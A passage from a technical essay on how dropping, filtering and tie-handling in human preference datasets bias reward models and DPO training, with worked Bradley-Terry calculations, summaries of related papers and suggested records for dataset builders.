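| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How to handle a request that may be harmful | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task the model may be unable to do | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer the request at all | 5% | 4% |
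| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

The blue-sky pair would fall under complexity, since only one response uses a technical term. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. HelpSteer2 probably has zeros for safety and for competing refusals because its builders excluded unsafe prompts before anyone compared responses.

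*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, with more than 75 per cent influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. If so, an agreement filter mostly removes real differences of opinion. This is the best available evidence, but the method has weaknesses. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs and didn't ask the annotators. Every cause on their list is a feature of the prompt or the responses, so they would attribute a misclick or a careless reading to something like verbosity if one response happened to be longer. When three of the researchers coded 50 more pairs from each dataset to test the list, they agreed only moderately, with an unweighted kappa of just under 0.6.

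The percentages also describe only the contested pairs. Responses often differ in length even when everyone agrees which is better, so showing that filtering makes length differences rarer in the remaining data would require coding a sample of uncontested pairs in the same way.

Errors in the responses contributed to about one in seven diverging MultiPref pairs and one in four diverging HelpSteer2 pairs. Those pairs may well have a right answer that some annotators missed, which is the situation agreement filters are meant to handle. A dataset builder could sort contested pairs by cause, send the ones with errors back for checking, and keep the disagreements about length or format as they are.

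### How models treat divided pairs

Even if the labels no longer show the disagreement, a reward model might still identify contested comparisons by giving the two responses similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by treating a small gap in scores as a prediction that people would disagree. It measured the probability that a strongly contested pair gets a smaller gap than one without such disagreement, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

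Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Bradley-Terry models trained on one combined label per pair scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had trained on their filtered data, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on every individual vote did no better overall, scoring 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

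Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response as well as an average did better, reaching 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. They were about as accurate as the standard models at predicting individual votes. A different design, which predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These modest results suggest that the text of a pair contains some information about whether people will disagree, but not enough to identify most contested pairs reliably.

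AI judges were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of diverging pairs and 73.1 per cent of pairs on which the annotators agreed, but in 42.6 per cent of pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the judge picked a winner in 57.3 per cent of diverging pairs and 64.6 per cent of agreed ones.

The judge could reasonably pick a winner when annotators disagreed, since three out of four may have preferred the same response. But it also consistently favoured certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge favoured the answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. For unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

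*Diverging Preferences* therefore recommends removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use AI judges. This is also an agreement filter, but it is well justified, because a benchmark that allows only one winner unfairly penalises a system for asking a clarifying question, even if many users would want the question. But removing such prompts from training data leaves the reward model with no examples of how people responded to the choice.

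### Removing annotators instead of pairs

Some filters remove people whose answers seem unreliable. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such filtering on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points. Because these are ratings of single prompts, the result applies to preference pairs only by analogy.

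The 13.2-point figure is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating passed 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.6 per cent could be 17 flips out of about 91 prompts or all 28 out of about 150. If it combines the two, removing the inconsistent half alone changed about 11 per cent of verdicts, which is still a large effect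 for a step that many teams would regard as routine cleaning.

The filter may remove noise, since many PluriHarms annotators gave erratic answers. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't appear to single out a recognisable social group.

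They regard the lower ratings from inconsistent annotators as evidence against ordinary noise, which they expect to be symmetric. But random answers on a scale with fixed ends can shift an average. Suppose a set of prompts deserves an average rating of 80, and an annotator answers at random 44 per cent of the time, with those answers averaging 50. The annotator's overall average will be about 67, 13 points too low. Noise alone could therefore produce a gap of the reported size.

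The other interpretation is that the filter removes views. Whether it does depends partly on how inconsistency is defined. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes such as privacy, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. They didn't check whether people gave the same answer twice. By their measure, someone who rates every privacy prompt at 85 is more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about protecting personal data and 90 to a request for help with stalking, although the second person may have read the prompts more carefully.

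A filter based on this measure could therefore favour people who judge by topic over people who judge case by case. If people who judge case by case tend to be more permissive, removing them raises the average harm rating without making the ratings more accurate. Consistent with this, more inconsistent people tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Under either interpretation, an annotator's chance of removal is related to the ratings that would be lost, so the missing ratings aren't a random sample.

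Having the removed annotators rate the same prompts again could help distinguish the two interpretations. Their low ratings should fall on different prompts each time if they are noise, and on the same prompts if they reflect a permissive view. The reactor example and others like it show that some of the inconsistency is noise, but the theme-based measure can't separate noise from permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

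### Labels that a reward model rejects

The filters so far rely on human disagreement. A filter based on model agreement would remove a different set of labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in every pair from five open datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs). In the first four, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs, so a filter that required agreement would drop 20 to 30 per cent of their labels.

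Those labels aren't necessarily wrong. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it isn't fully independent of that dataset or of TuluDPO, which includes UltraFeedback material. Even a perfect reward model's scores would conflict with many individual votes. If 75 per cent of people prefer response 1, the correct scores favour it, but a quarter of individual votes would still go to response 2. Many of the labels also come from models. UltraFeedback's, for example, are based on scores from GPT-4, and Djuhera and colleagues note that human judges agreed with them only 59 to 68 per cent of the time.

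Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, whose builder made the rejected responses by inserting bugs into working code. A model can recognise a bug more easily than it can predict whether people will prefer a long answer or a short one. A model-agreement filter will therefore probably remove comparisons that depend on taste more often than those with a checkable answer.

Such filtering can help. Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs whose labels conflicted with FsfairX's scores from each dataset, then trained two language models with DPO on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Filtering raised the average score over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Some of the removed labels were probably mistakes, or at least unhelpful for these tasks. But the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, so a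 model could improve on all of them while getting worse at giving a minority of users the kind of answer they prefer.

The filters also changed which subjects the data covered. For a combined dataset, Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs with a well-written prompt, a chosen response that FsfairX preferred, and a high enough score for that response. The share of information-seeking prompts was 20 percentage points lower than in TuluDPO, their largest source, by one of the paper's counts and 7 points lower by another. Reasoning prompts also became less common. The first version did worse than TuluDPO at following instructions and at coding. The team added mathematics and coding pairs, then relaxed the prompt standard to bring back 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, and the scores recovered.

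## What does dropping comparisons do to a reward model?

Dropping comparisons can raise a reward model's benchmark scores and still bias its estimates of what people prefer, or of how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a short calculation gives the size of this bias.

### How far the log-odds move

Suppose that a vote for response 1 survives with probability k1 and a vote for response 2 with probability k2. If a share p of people prefer response 1, the surviving votes stand in the ratio k1 × p to k2 × (1 − p). Dropping has multiplied the odds by k1/k2. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so

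log-odds among kept labels = D + log(k1/k2)

The earlier blue-sky filter had k1 = 0.9 and k2 = 0.5, and it turned 70 per cent support into 81 per cent. At 70 per cent, D is 0.85. Adding log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.59, gives 1.44, which corresponds to 81 per cent.

The result is much older than preference data. Epidemiologists who study a rare disease often recruit every patient they can find but only a small sample of healthy people, so a person's chance of entering the study depends heavily on the outcome. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2023), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, show that in a logistic regression this shifts the intercept, or constant term, by the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' chances of entering the study, and leaves the other coefficients, such as the effect of smoking, unchanged. *Surprise sampling* (2020) credits the underlying theory to papers from 1972 and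 1979. Whether this should reassure a developer depends on how k1/k2 varies from pair to pair.

If k1 = k2 for every pair, the shift is zero and the kept labels are unbiased, however many are missing. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal point out that regression on complete cases requires only that the losses don't depend on the outcome once the explanatory variables are fixed, although statisticians often say it requires data missing completely at random. A reward model's explanatory variables are the prompt and the two responses, but not who voted, so losing some voters' labels more often than others' can bias it. In the earlier example, if people without physics training skip the blue-sky pair half the time, a 70 per cent preference looks like 77 per cent.

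A ratio that differs from 1 but never changes is also fairly harmless. For example, votes for whichever response appears first on the screen might be kept more often. The reward model's scores can't account for this constant, because anything added to both scores cancels out, but the developer can add a separate position term to the formula. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) mentions an analysis of baseball that uses such a term for home advantage. If the order on the screen is random, developers don't need the term, because each response appears first half the time and the effect averages out. If one model's answers always appear first, developers can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

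Dropping comparisons distorts the reward model when the ratio k1/k2 varies with the responses. Suppose that 90 per cent of votes for an answer with bullet points are kept, but only 60 per cent of votes for an answer without them. Whenever only one answer has bullet points, the shift is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, in its favour. The reward model learns to add 0.41 for bullet points because of the dropped labels, not because anyone preferred them. It can still fit the kept labels perfectly well. If the chance of keeping a label depends only on the winning response, log(k1/k2) is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, which is the form a Bradley-Terry model assumes for the log-odds.

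### Requiring three annotators to agree

Agreement filters shift the log-odds by an amount that grows with D. If a builder keeps only pairs on which three independent votes agree, a vote survives only if the other two match it, so k1 = p² and k2 = (1 − p)². The ratio k1/k2 is the square of the original odds, so its logarithm is 2D. Adding this to D gives log-odds of 3D among the kept pairs.

The table shows the effect, along with that of a majority vote, which also reduces three votes to one label but drops no pairs.

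| Share who prefer response 1 | Majority labels for response 1 | Unanimous labels for response 1 | Pairs that survive the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 77% | 28% |
| 70% | 78% | 93% | 37% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | 73% |

Some of the exaggeration therefore comes from combining votes and would occur even without a filter. For close pairs, a majority vote multiplies the log-odds by about 1.5 and a unanimity rule by 3. When a pair has three usable grades, HelpSteer2-Preference's rules in effect require all three to favor the same response.

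The factor of 3 applies to pairs that the reward model can distinguish. If it cannot distinguish evenly split pairs from an equal number of pairs that divide people 90 to 10, the average preference across them is 70 per cent, but it rises to 87 per cent in the unanimous labels. This is less than the 93 per cent that a factor of 3 would give, but still a large exaggeration.

The unanimity rule reduces the apparent share of people who prefer the plain account of the sky from 30 per cent to 7 per cent. Research on other kinds of labels suggests that such losses matter in practice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts labelled for hate and offensiveness, and found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident where annotators had split. The paper tested one dataset and one family of models, and only hypothesises that the finding extends to reward models. *Understanding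 Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups regarded some identifiable kinds of content as unsafe when the majority had called it safe.

Majority views can disappear too. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), people could select several responses to the same prompt. On 79 per cent of prompts, choosing a single winner would discard at least one other response that had also reached the majority threshold. The corpus has only 321 recorded choices, but it shows that a two-way label can mark a response as worse when people found both acceptable.

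### Why the size of the scores matters

Tripling every D leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but it affects training because developers weigh the scores against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives the standard solution to that trade-off. In the ideal model, the odds of response 1 over response 2 are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(D/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. Tripling D therefore has the same effect as cutting β to a third.

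Their experiments use β = 0.1. With that value and a starting model that gives two responses equal probability, if 52.5 per cent of people prefer response 1, D is 0.1 and the trained model chooses response 1 over response 2 about 73 per cent of the time. A unanimity filter raises this to 95 per cent. If 70 per cent of people prefer response 1, the figure is above 99.9 per cent even without a filter. At this setting, training nearly eliminates the less popular answer to most questions with or without the filter, and the filter adds questions on which people are almost evenly divided.

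A developer who tunes β by looking at the trained model's answers can undo a uniform tripling of reward differences by making β three times as large. Uneven filtering is harder to correct. Suppose accuracy comparisons come from a source that keeps every vote, and tone comparisons come from one that requires unanimity. A response that is better by 1 on accuracy and worse by 0.5 on tone should score 0.5 higher overall. After the filter, its disadvantage on tone becomes 1.5, so it scores 0.5 lower, and no single value of β can correct the reversed ranking.

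*MIRA* (2026), which trains a model to generate videos of hands handling objects, applies a no-dissent rule to automatic measures of different qualities instead of to people's judgements. Each of three measures rates a video as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The winner of a pair must have at least two favourable ratings and no unfavourable ones, and the loser must have at least two unfavourable ratings and no favourable ones. The winner is therefore never rated worse than the loser on any measure, so the pairs contain no direct information about how much of one quality is worth giving up for another.

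### Ties under two models

What dropping ties does depends on why people call a tie. In one account, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, annotators perceive the difference between two responses with some random error and call a tie when the perceived difference is too small. A parameter θ sets the threshold, and θ = 1 means no ties:

P(response 1 wins) = 1/(1 + θ exp(−D))

P(response 2 wins) = 1/(1 + θ exp(D))

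With θ = 2 and D = 1, response 1 wins 57.6 per cent of the time, response 2 wins 15.5 per cent, and the other 26.9 per cent are ties. If the builder drops the ties, the log-odds in the remaining comparisons are log(57.6/15.5), or 1.31, which is higher than D.

The formula for k1 and k2 explains the excess. Under this model, 73.1 per cent of annotators lean towards response 1, even slightly, and 26.9 per cent towards response 2. Those who lean towards response 1, the better response, tend to perceive a bigger difference, so fewer of them call a tie. About 79 per cent of them vote for it, while only 58 per cent of those who lean towards response 2 vote for that one. The excess is log(0.79/0.58), or about 0.31.

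Builders can instead give annotators no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that annotators who see a tie then choose at random, so each response gets half of the 26.9 per cent that would have been ties, and the log-odds fall to 0.90. They prove that under this assumption the estimated difference is always too small, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2. Dropping the ties exaggerates D by up to log θ, which is 0.69 for the same θ. Forcing a choice has a smaller maximum error, and it causes no bias if annotators follow their slight preferences instead of guessing.

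Davidson proposed another account in 1970. His model gives the three outcomes probabilities in these proportions, where ν controls how common ties are:

response 1 : response 2 : tie = exp(D/2) : exp(−D/2) : 2ν

In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is exp(D) whatever the value of ν, so dropping ties causes no bias. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Davidson built this property in because he wanted the odds of winning to equal the ratio of the items' strengths. The Rao-Kupper model lacks this property.

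The same votes can fit either model. Suppose that 576 of 1,000 annotators choose response 1, 155 choose response 2 and 269 call a tie. D is then 1 under the Rao-Kupper model and 1.31 under Davidson's. An analyst needs comparisons among several responses to tell the models apart. Suppose the Rao-Kupper model is right, and A scores 1 higher than B, which scores 1 higher than C. The log-odds without ties are then 1.31 for each of those pairs and 2.52 for A against C, where Davidson's model would give 2.62. With only these three responses, an analyst would need more than 10,000 votes on each pair to detect this difference reliably. In most preference data, then, an analyst's conclusion about whether dropping ties biased the scores depends largely on which model they assume.

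How ties are handled matters less when they are rare. Cattelan analyses a survey in which 303 Vienna students compared six universities two at a time, and about 11 per cent of answers expressed no preference. On a scale where Stockholm is zero, London scores 0.982 if each tie counts as half a vote for each side and 0.998 in a model with a tie category. The other universities' scores differ even less. These estimates use a normal distribution instead of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic one, but the small shrinkage from counting ties as half votes is in the direction Liu, Ge and Zhu predict.

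Results from training experiments are also mixed. Chen and colleagues had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair, with the slightly higher one labelled as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered translation quality, which supports the common practice of dropping them. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who discard pairs with similar responses. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models could use the ties without that loss. With both ordinary DPO and these versions, adding ties kept the trained model closer to the starting one. The best fit to an evenly matched pair leaves the model's starting odds unchanged, so dropping ties removes data that would limit how far the model moves. *RENEW* (2026), which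 trains a model to predict the results of actions in simple simulated environments, compared dropping ties with giving them a target of one half and found only small, inconsistent differences.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to correct the bias from forced choices. On a large set of human comparisons, their correction raised a very small model's accuracy from 53 to 60 per cent. But the correction changes only the size of a score difference, not its sign, so with a perfect fit it couldn't change which response scores higher. The gain must come from some other effect on how a limited model trains. They had no human-labelled ties to test. They asked two AI judges to find ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and one found 847 and the other 3,553.

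### Keeping only some ranks

Builders often collect a ranking of several responses and keep only part of it. For example, some keep only a prompt's best-scoring and worst-scoring responses and pair them. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, study this kind of missing data, in which the chance that a response is dropped depends only on its rank.

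In Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues' example, responses A, B and C have strengths 14, 5 and 1. People's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which each place goes to one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its strength. The table shows the share of comparisons that the stronger response wins if the builder keeps every comparison, only each person's top two, or only their first and last choices. The first two columns of percentages come from their paper, and the third follows from the same model.

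| Comparison | All kept | Top two kept | First and last kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 74% | 71% | 88% |
| A against C | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| B against C | 83% | 56% | 86% |

Keeping only the top two choices from each ranking makes C look much better than it is, because C rarely ranks that high, and when it does, the ranker probably likes it. Keeping only the first and last choices exaggerates the differences between options, as an agreement filter does.

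The winner of each comparison stays the same in every column. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that this always holds for pairs of ranks under the Plackett-Luce model, as long as no two strengths are equal. Two ranking methods therefore recover the true order from enough data. One counts how many rivals each response beats more than half the time, and the other finds the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model also did well in their simulations, but they did not prove that it recovers the true order.

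The guarantee fails for other kinds of rankings. Suppose that 80 per cent of people rank A first, B second and C third, while the rest rank A last and split evenly between B and C for first place. If the builder keeps only the comparison between each person's second and third choices, A appears in the data only when somebody has ranked it last. It loses every comparison it appears in, even though 80 per cent of people rank it first. A population with a large majority and a small, strongly opposed minority could produce rankings like these.

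### Labels that must match a model

A model-agreement filter keeps a label only if it matches the filtering model's prediction. If the model predicts that response 1 wins, k1 = 1 and k2 = 0, so log(k1/k2) is infinite whatever the value of D. The kept labels are therefore identical whether people prefer response 1 by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. The two cases differ only in how often the pair is kept, which a user can't observe once the builder has deleted the rejected pairs.

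A reward model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the filter's predictions. If it can reproduce all of them, it can keep lowering its training loss by increasing the score differences, unless early stopping or some other constraint limits their size.

The quality of the kept labels then depends on the filtering model. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared the labels kept by different filters with human judgements. People agreed with 69 per cent of the labels when an existing reward model did the filtering, and with 86 per cent when a pair of stronger models did. This is good evidence for the stronger filter, and 86 per cent agreement may be most of what a developer needs for questions that have a right answer. On matters of taste, agreement rates don't show whether filtering has removed real disagreement. If 70 per cent of people prefer response 1 and the filter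 keeps only labels that match the majority, 70 per cent of people will agree with the kept labels, but those labels will make the preference look unanimous.

Reversing the filter creates a similar problem. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular cultures. It keeps a group's comparisons only if a global reward model gets them wrong, to avoid training on preferences that everyone shares. Every remaining label contradicts the global model, so without some correction, a reward model trained only on those labels would overstate how different the group is.

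Statisticians who have to discard most of a large dataset also favour labels that a model predicts poorly. In *Local case-control sampling* (2013), a preliminary model predicts each outcome, and the analyst keeps a label with probability equal to the size of the prediction error. If the preliminary model gives response 1 a 90 per cent chance, the analyst keeps a vote for it 10 per cent of the time and a vote for response 2 90 per cent of the time. The shift is then log(0.1/0.9), which is minus the preliminary model's log-odds, so the analyst can correct for it by adding those log-odds back. The correction works because the analyst chose k1 and k2 and neither is zero. *Surprise sampling* reports that with a good preliminary model and a correctly specified main model, the estimates have only twice the variance of those from the full data. A model-agreement filter deletes the labels that this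 method is most likely to keep.

### Fair losses and a limited model

Even when k1 = k2 for every pair, dropping changes which pairs the reward model is trained on. If the model could represent everyone's preferences exactly, the only effect would be lost precision. A misspecified model can't match those preferences with any setting of its parameters, so training trades off errors across pairs and gives the most weight to the pairs with the most labels.

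Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO weights its error on each pair of responses by the number of times that pair was compared. They illustrate how this can cause problems with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. Their deliberately crude model has only one adjustable number, a, and in effect scores the responses a, −a and 0, so it can't fit the true differences.

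With 1,000 labels on each pair, the best fit is a = −0.43, and the model correctly ranks the second response highest. Deleting 800 labels at random from each of the two pairs that include the second response changes the best fit to a = 0.13. The model then ranks the first response highest and the second response, which is the best, last. The deletions did not depend on the votes, so the surviving labels on each pair are unbiased.

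A language model has billions of parameters, so real effects are presumably less dramatic. But a flexible model can face the same difficulty if users want different things, because the average of several groups' Bradley-Terry preferences doesn't generally follow a Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which raising a third response's share of the samples from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with infinite data. An agreement filter can change these shares because it removes more comparisons for some responses than for others.

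The older reassurance from epidemiology about case-control sampling has the same limit. *Local case-control sampling* warns that the ordinary method may give the wrong coefficients when the logistic model is misspecified, and it calls such misspecification ubiquitous in real applications.

### The case for filtering

Builders filter because some labels are wrong, and wrong labels also bias the data. If annotators accidentally choose the wrong response 10 per cent of the time, a 70 per cent preference appears as 66 per cent. Such errors move the log-odds towards zero, and filtering by agreement has the opposite effect. If builders keep only the comparisons on which three annotators agree, the 66 per cent becomes 88 per cent, which overstates the original 70 per cent preference. For a factual question with one right answer, though, that exaggeration would be welcome.

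A filter that removed only errors would be better still, but errors are hard to identify. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed some labels in simulated data and tested methods for finding them. Two existing methods caught nearly all the reversals, but one also flagged 14 to 18 per cent of the correct comparisons and the other flagged 28 to 37 per cent. The paper's own method flagged about 1 per cent of the correct comparisons and found between 70 and 98 per cent of the reversals, depending on how obvious they were. This method used clean data for tuning, which a builder may not have.

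Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence for filtering in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on a large set of human comparisons, used it to measure the score gap in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained new reward models and used them to train three language models. GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with the responses people had chosen in the original data. The table gives the share of comparisons the language model won, using the best result for each kind of subset.

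| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

With 512 test prompts, the smallest of the three gains over using all the pairs, about 5 points, could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Performance generally peaked when 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs remained and fell as the filter became stricter. Lin and colleagues suggest that it fell because the reward model had begun to learn an oversimplified preference.

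They also found signs that the low-gap labels were of little use. GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and with 83 per cent in the fifth with the largest. The low-gap labels may be mostly noise, or GPT-4's preferences may differ from people's when the choice is close. Either way, removing these labels should help a developer who judges success by GPT-4's verdicts.

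Unlike a model-agreement filter, this filter uses the size of the predicted gap and ignores which response won, so k1 and k2 should be nearly equal for a given pair. They may differ slightly because the first reward model was trained on the same labels, and a label that contradicts the others tends to narrow the gap. The method's success supports choosing pairs by their predicted gap, but provides little evidence about deleting labels that disagree with a prediction. Filtering made the new reward models more confident without making them noticeably more accurate at predicting held-out labels.

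Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They compare the training penalty from a single label with the average penalty under the true probabilities, and conclude that the error shrinks as preferences become stronger. The derivation multiplies an average involving p by an average involving D as if the two were unrelated, but the paper calculates p from D. Without that step, each pair contributes (1 − p)² × D², which is zero for an even pair, largest for a preference of about 78 per cent, and small again for very strong preferences. A correctly specified Bradley-Terry model also learns more about D from one vote on a close pair than on a lopsided one, so close comparisons aren't inherently poor data.

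A recent experiment suggests that many pairs can be dropped with little loss, at least on a standard test. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap between two responses' rubric scores from one to five cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent, and was highest at a gap of three. The sweep did not include an unfiltered run.

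## Can the kept data show whether dropping depended on preference?

Suppose annotators compare a technical explanation with a plain one in each of 100 similar pairs, with one vote per pair. The dataset has 40 votes for the technical explanation and 20 for the plain one, and the other 40 are missing. To work out what annotators preferred overall, a developer has to know whether the missing 40 votes resemble the 60 that remain, and no analysis of those 60 can show this.

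### Why rival accounts fit equally well

If the labels went missing at random, annotators chose the technical answer 67 per cent of the time, and each vote had a 60 per cent chance of being kept. If all the missing labels favoured the plain answer, annotators chose the technical answer only 40 per cent of the time, and all of those votes were kept while two thirds of the votes for the plain answer were lost. Both accounts reproduce the counts exactly, as does the opposite extreme, in which all the missing labels favoured the technical answer.

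| Account of the missing labels | True share for the technical answer | Technical votes that survive | Plain votes that survive | Predicted counts (technical, plain, missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random losses | 67% | 60% | 60% | 40, 20, 40 |
| All favoured the plain answer | 40% | 100% | 33% | 40, 20, 40 |
| All favoured the technical answer | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40, 20, 40 |

Any share of original votes for the technical answer between 40 and 80 per cent fits the data just as well. For a share p, the counts match if votes for the technical answer are kept with probability 0.4/p and votes for the plain one with probability 0.2/(1 − p). Gathering more data through the same process wouldn't help, because a million pairs in the same proportions would still fit every share in that range.

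In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is an MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. The two models generally predict different values for the missing data.

For a single label, the proof takes only a few lines. Any model gives a joint probability to the label Y and the retention indicator R, which splits into two factors:

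P(Y, R | z) = P(R | z) × P(Y | R, z)

This is the form of a pattern-mixture model, which describes kept and dropped comparisons separately. Nobody knows Y for a dropped comparison, so its contribution to the likelihood adds up the two possibilities:

P(R = 0 | z) × [P(Y = 1 | R = 0, z) + P(Y = 0 | R = 0, z)] = P(R = 0 | z)

The bracket equals 1 whatever the model assumes about the dropped labels, so an analyst can replace P(Y | R = 0, z) with any other distribution without changing the fit. Replacing it with P(Y | R = 1, z), the distribution among the kept labels, gives kept and dropped labels the same distribution given z, which is the MAR condition. In the example, this swap turns the second row of the table into the first. If a pair has several labels and only some are missing, the replacement must condition on the remaining labels, and finding it can require repeated calculation, but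 the conclusion is the same.

Analysts sometimes test for MNAR using only the kept data. To do this, they have to assume a particular formula for the preferences and for how labels get dropped. As Molenberghs and colleagues point out, analysts can't fully check that formula against the recorded data.

The survey before Slovenia's independence plebiscite is a rare case in which the true figure later became known. Molenberghs and colleagues compare nine models of its "don't know" answers. The models' estimates of the share of people who would turn out and vote for independence ranged from 74 to 89 per cent. Four of the models fitted the recorded answers perfectly, and the MAR counterpart they share gave 89.2 per cent. An earlier MAR analysis that also used answers to a question about secession gave 88.3 per cent. The actual share in the plebiscite, held four weeks after the survey, was 88.5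 per cent.

Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for using an MAR model as the main analysis. It is good evidence about that survey, but people who were undecided a month before a vote have little in common with pairs that a filter removed because annotators disagreed. The example also shows that settling the question takes outside data, since only the plebiscite result could distinguish between the models that fitted the survey data perfectly.

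A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels doesn't show whether dropping depended on preference either, because those labels have usually gone through the same process as the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about their hypothesis that stressful work shifts annotators' preferences. If the test labels come from the same stressed annotators, a reward model that has learned the shift will look accurate. An agreement filter causes the same problem if the builder applies it before setting aside the test set.

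### What builders should record

A builder who knows how the pipeline works doesn't have to rely on the kept labels. If a model-agreement filter removed labels, the builder knows without a statistical test that removal depended on them. If an agreement filter removed pairs and the builder saved the raw votes, the builder can read those votes. Skips are harder to check because there was never a vote to save. The following records would help with both removed pairs and skips.

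| What to record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Every vote, including those that a filter removes | How removed votes differ from kept ones |
| A reason for each skip, such as "I don't know the subject" or "I see no difference" | Whether the annotator had a preference to lose |
| An anonymous code for each annotator | Whether people who often skip choose differently when they do vote |
| Time spent on each comparison, including skipped ones | Whether the choice was close |
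| Session length, breaks and earlier tasks | Whether skips and preferences change together as conditions change |
| The guidelines and filter settings in force | Whether losses or preferences jump when the rules change |

Where records of working conditions are missing, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes an auditor can use. Timestamps show roughly how long a session lasted and when the annotator paused. The share of distressing prompts in an annotator's recent work stands in for exposure to upsetting material. An auditor can also check whether labeling patterns change suddenly when the vendor issues new guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that these substitutes can't identify a cause on their own.

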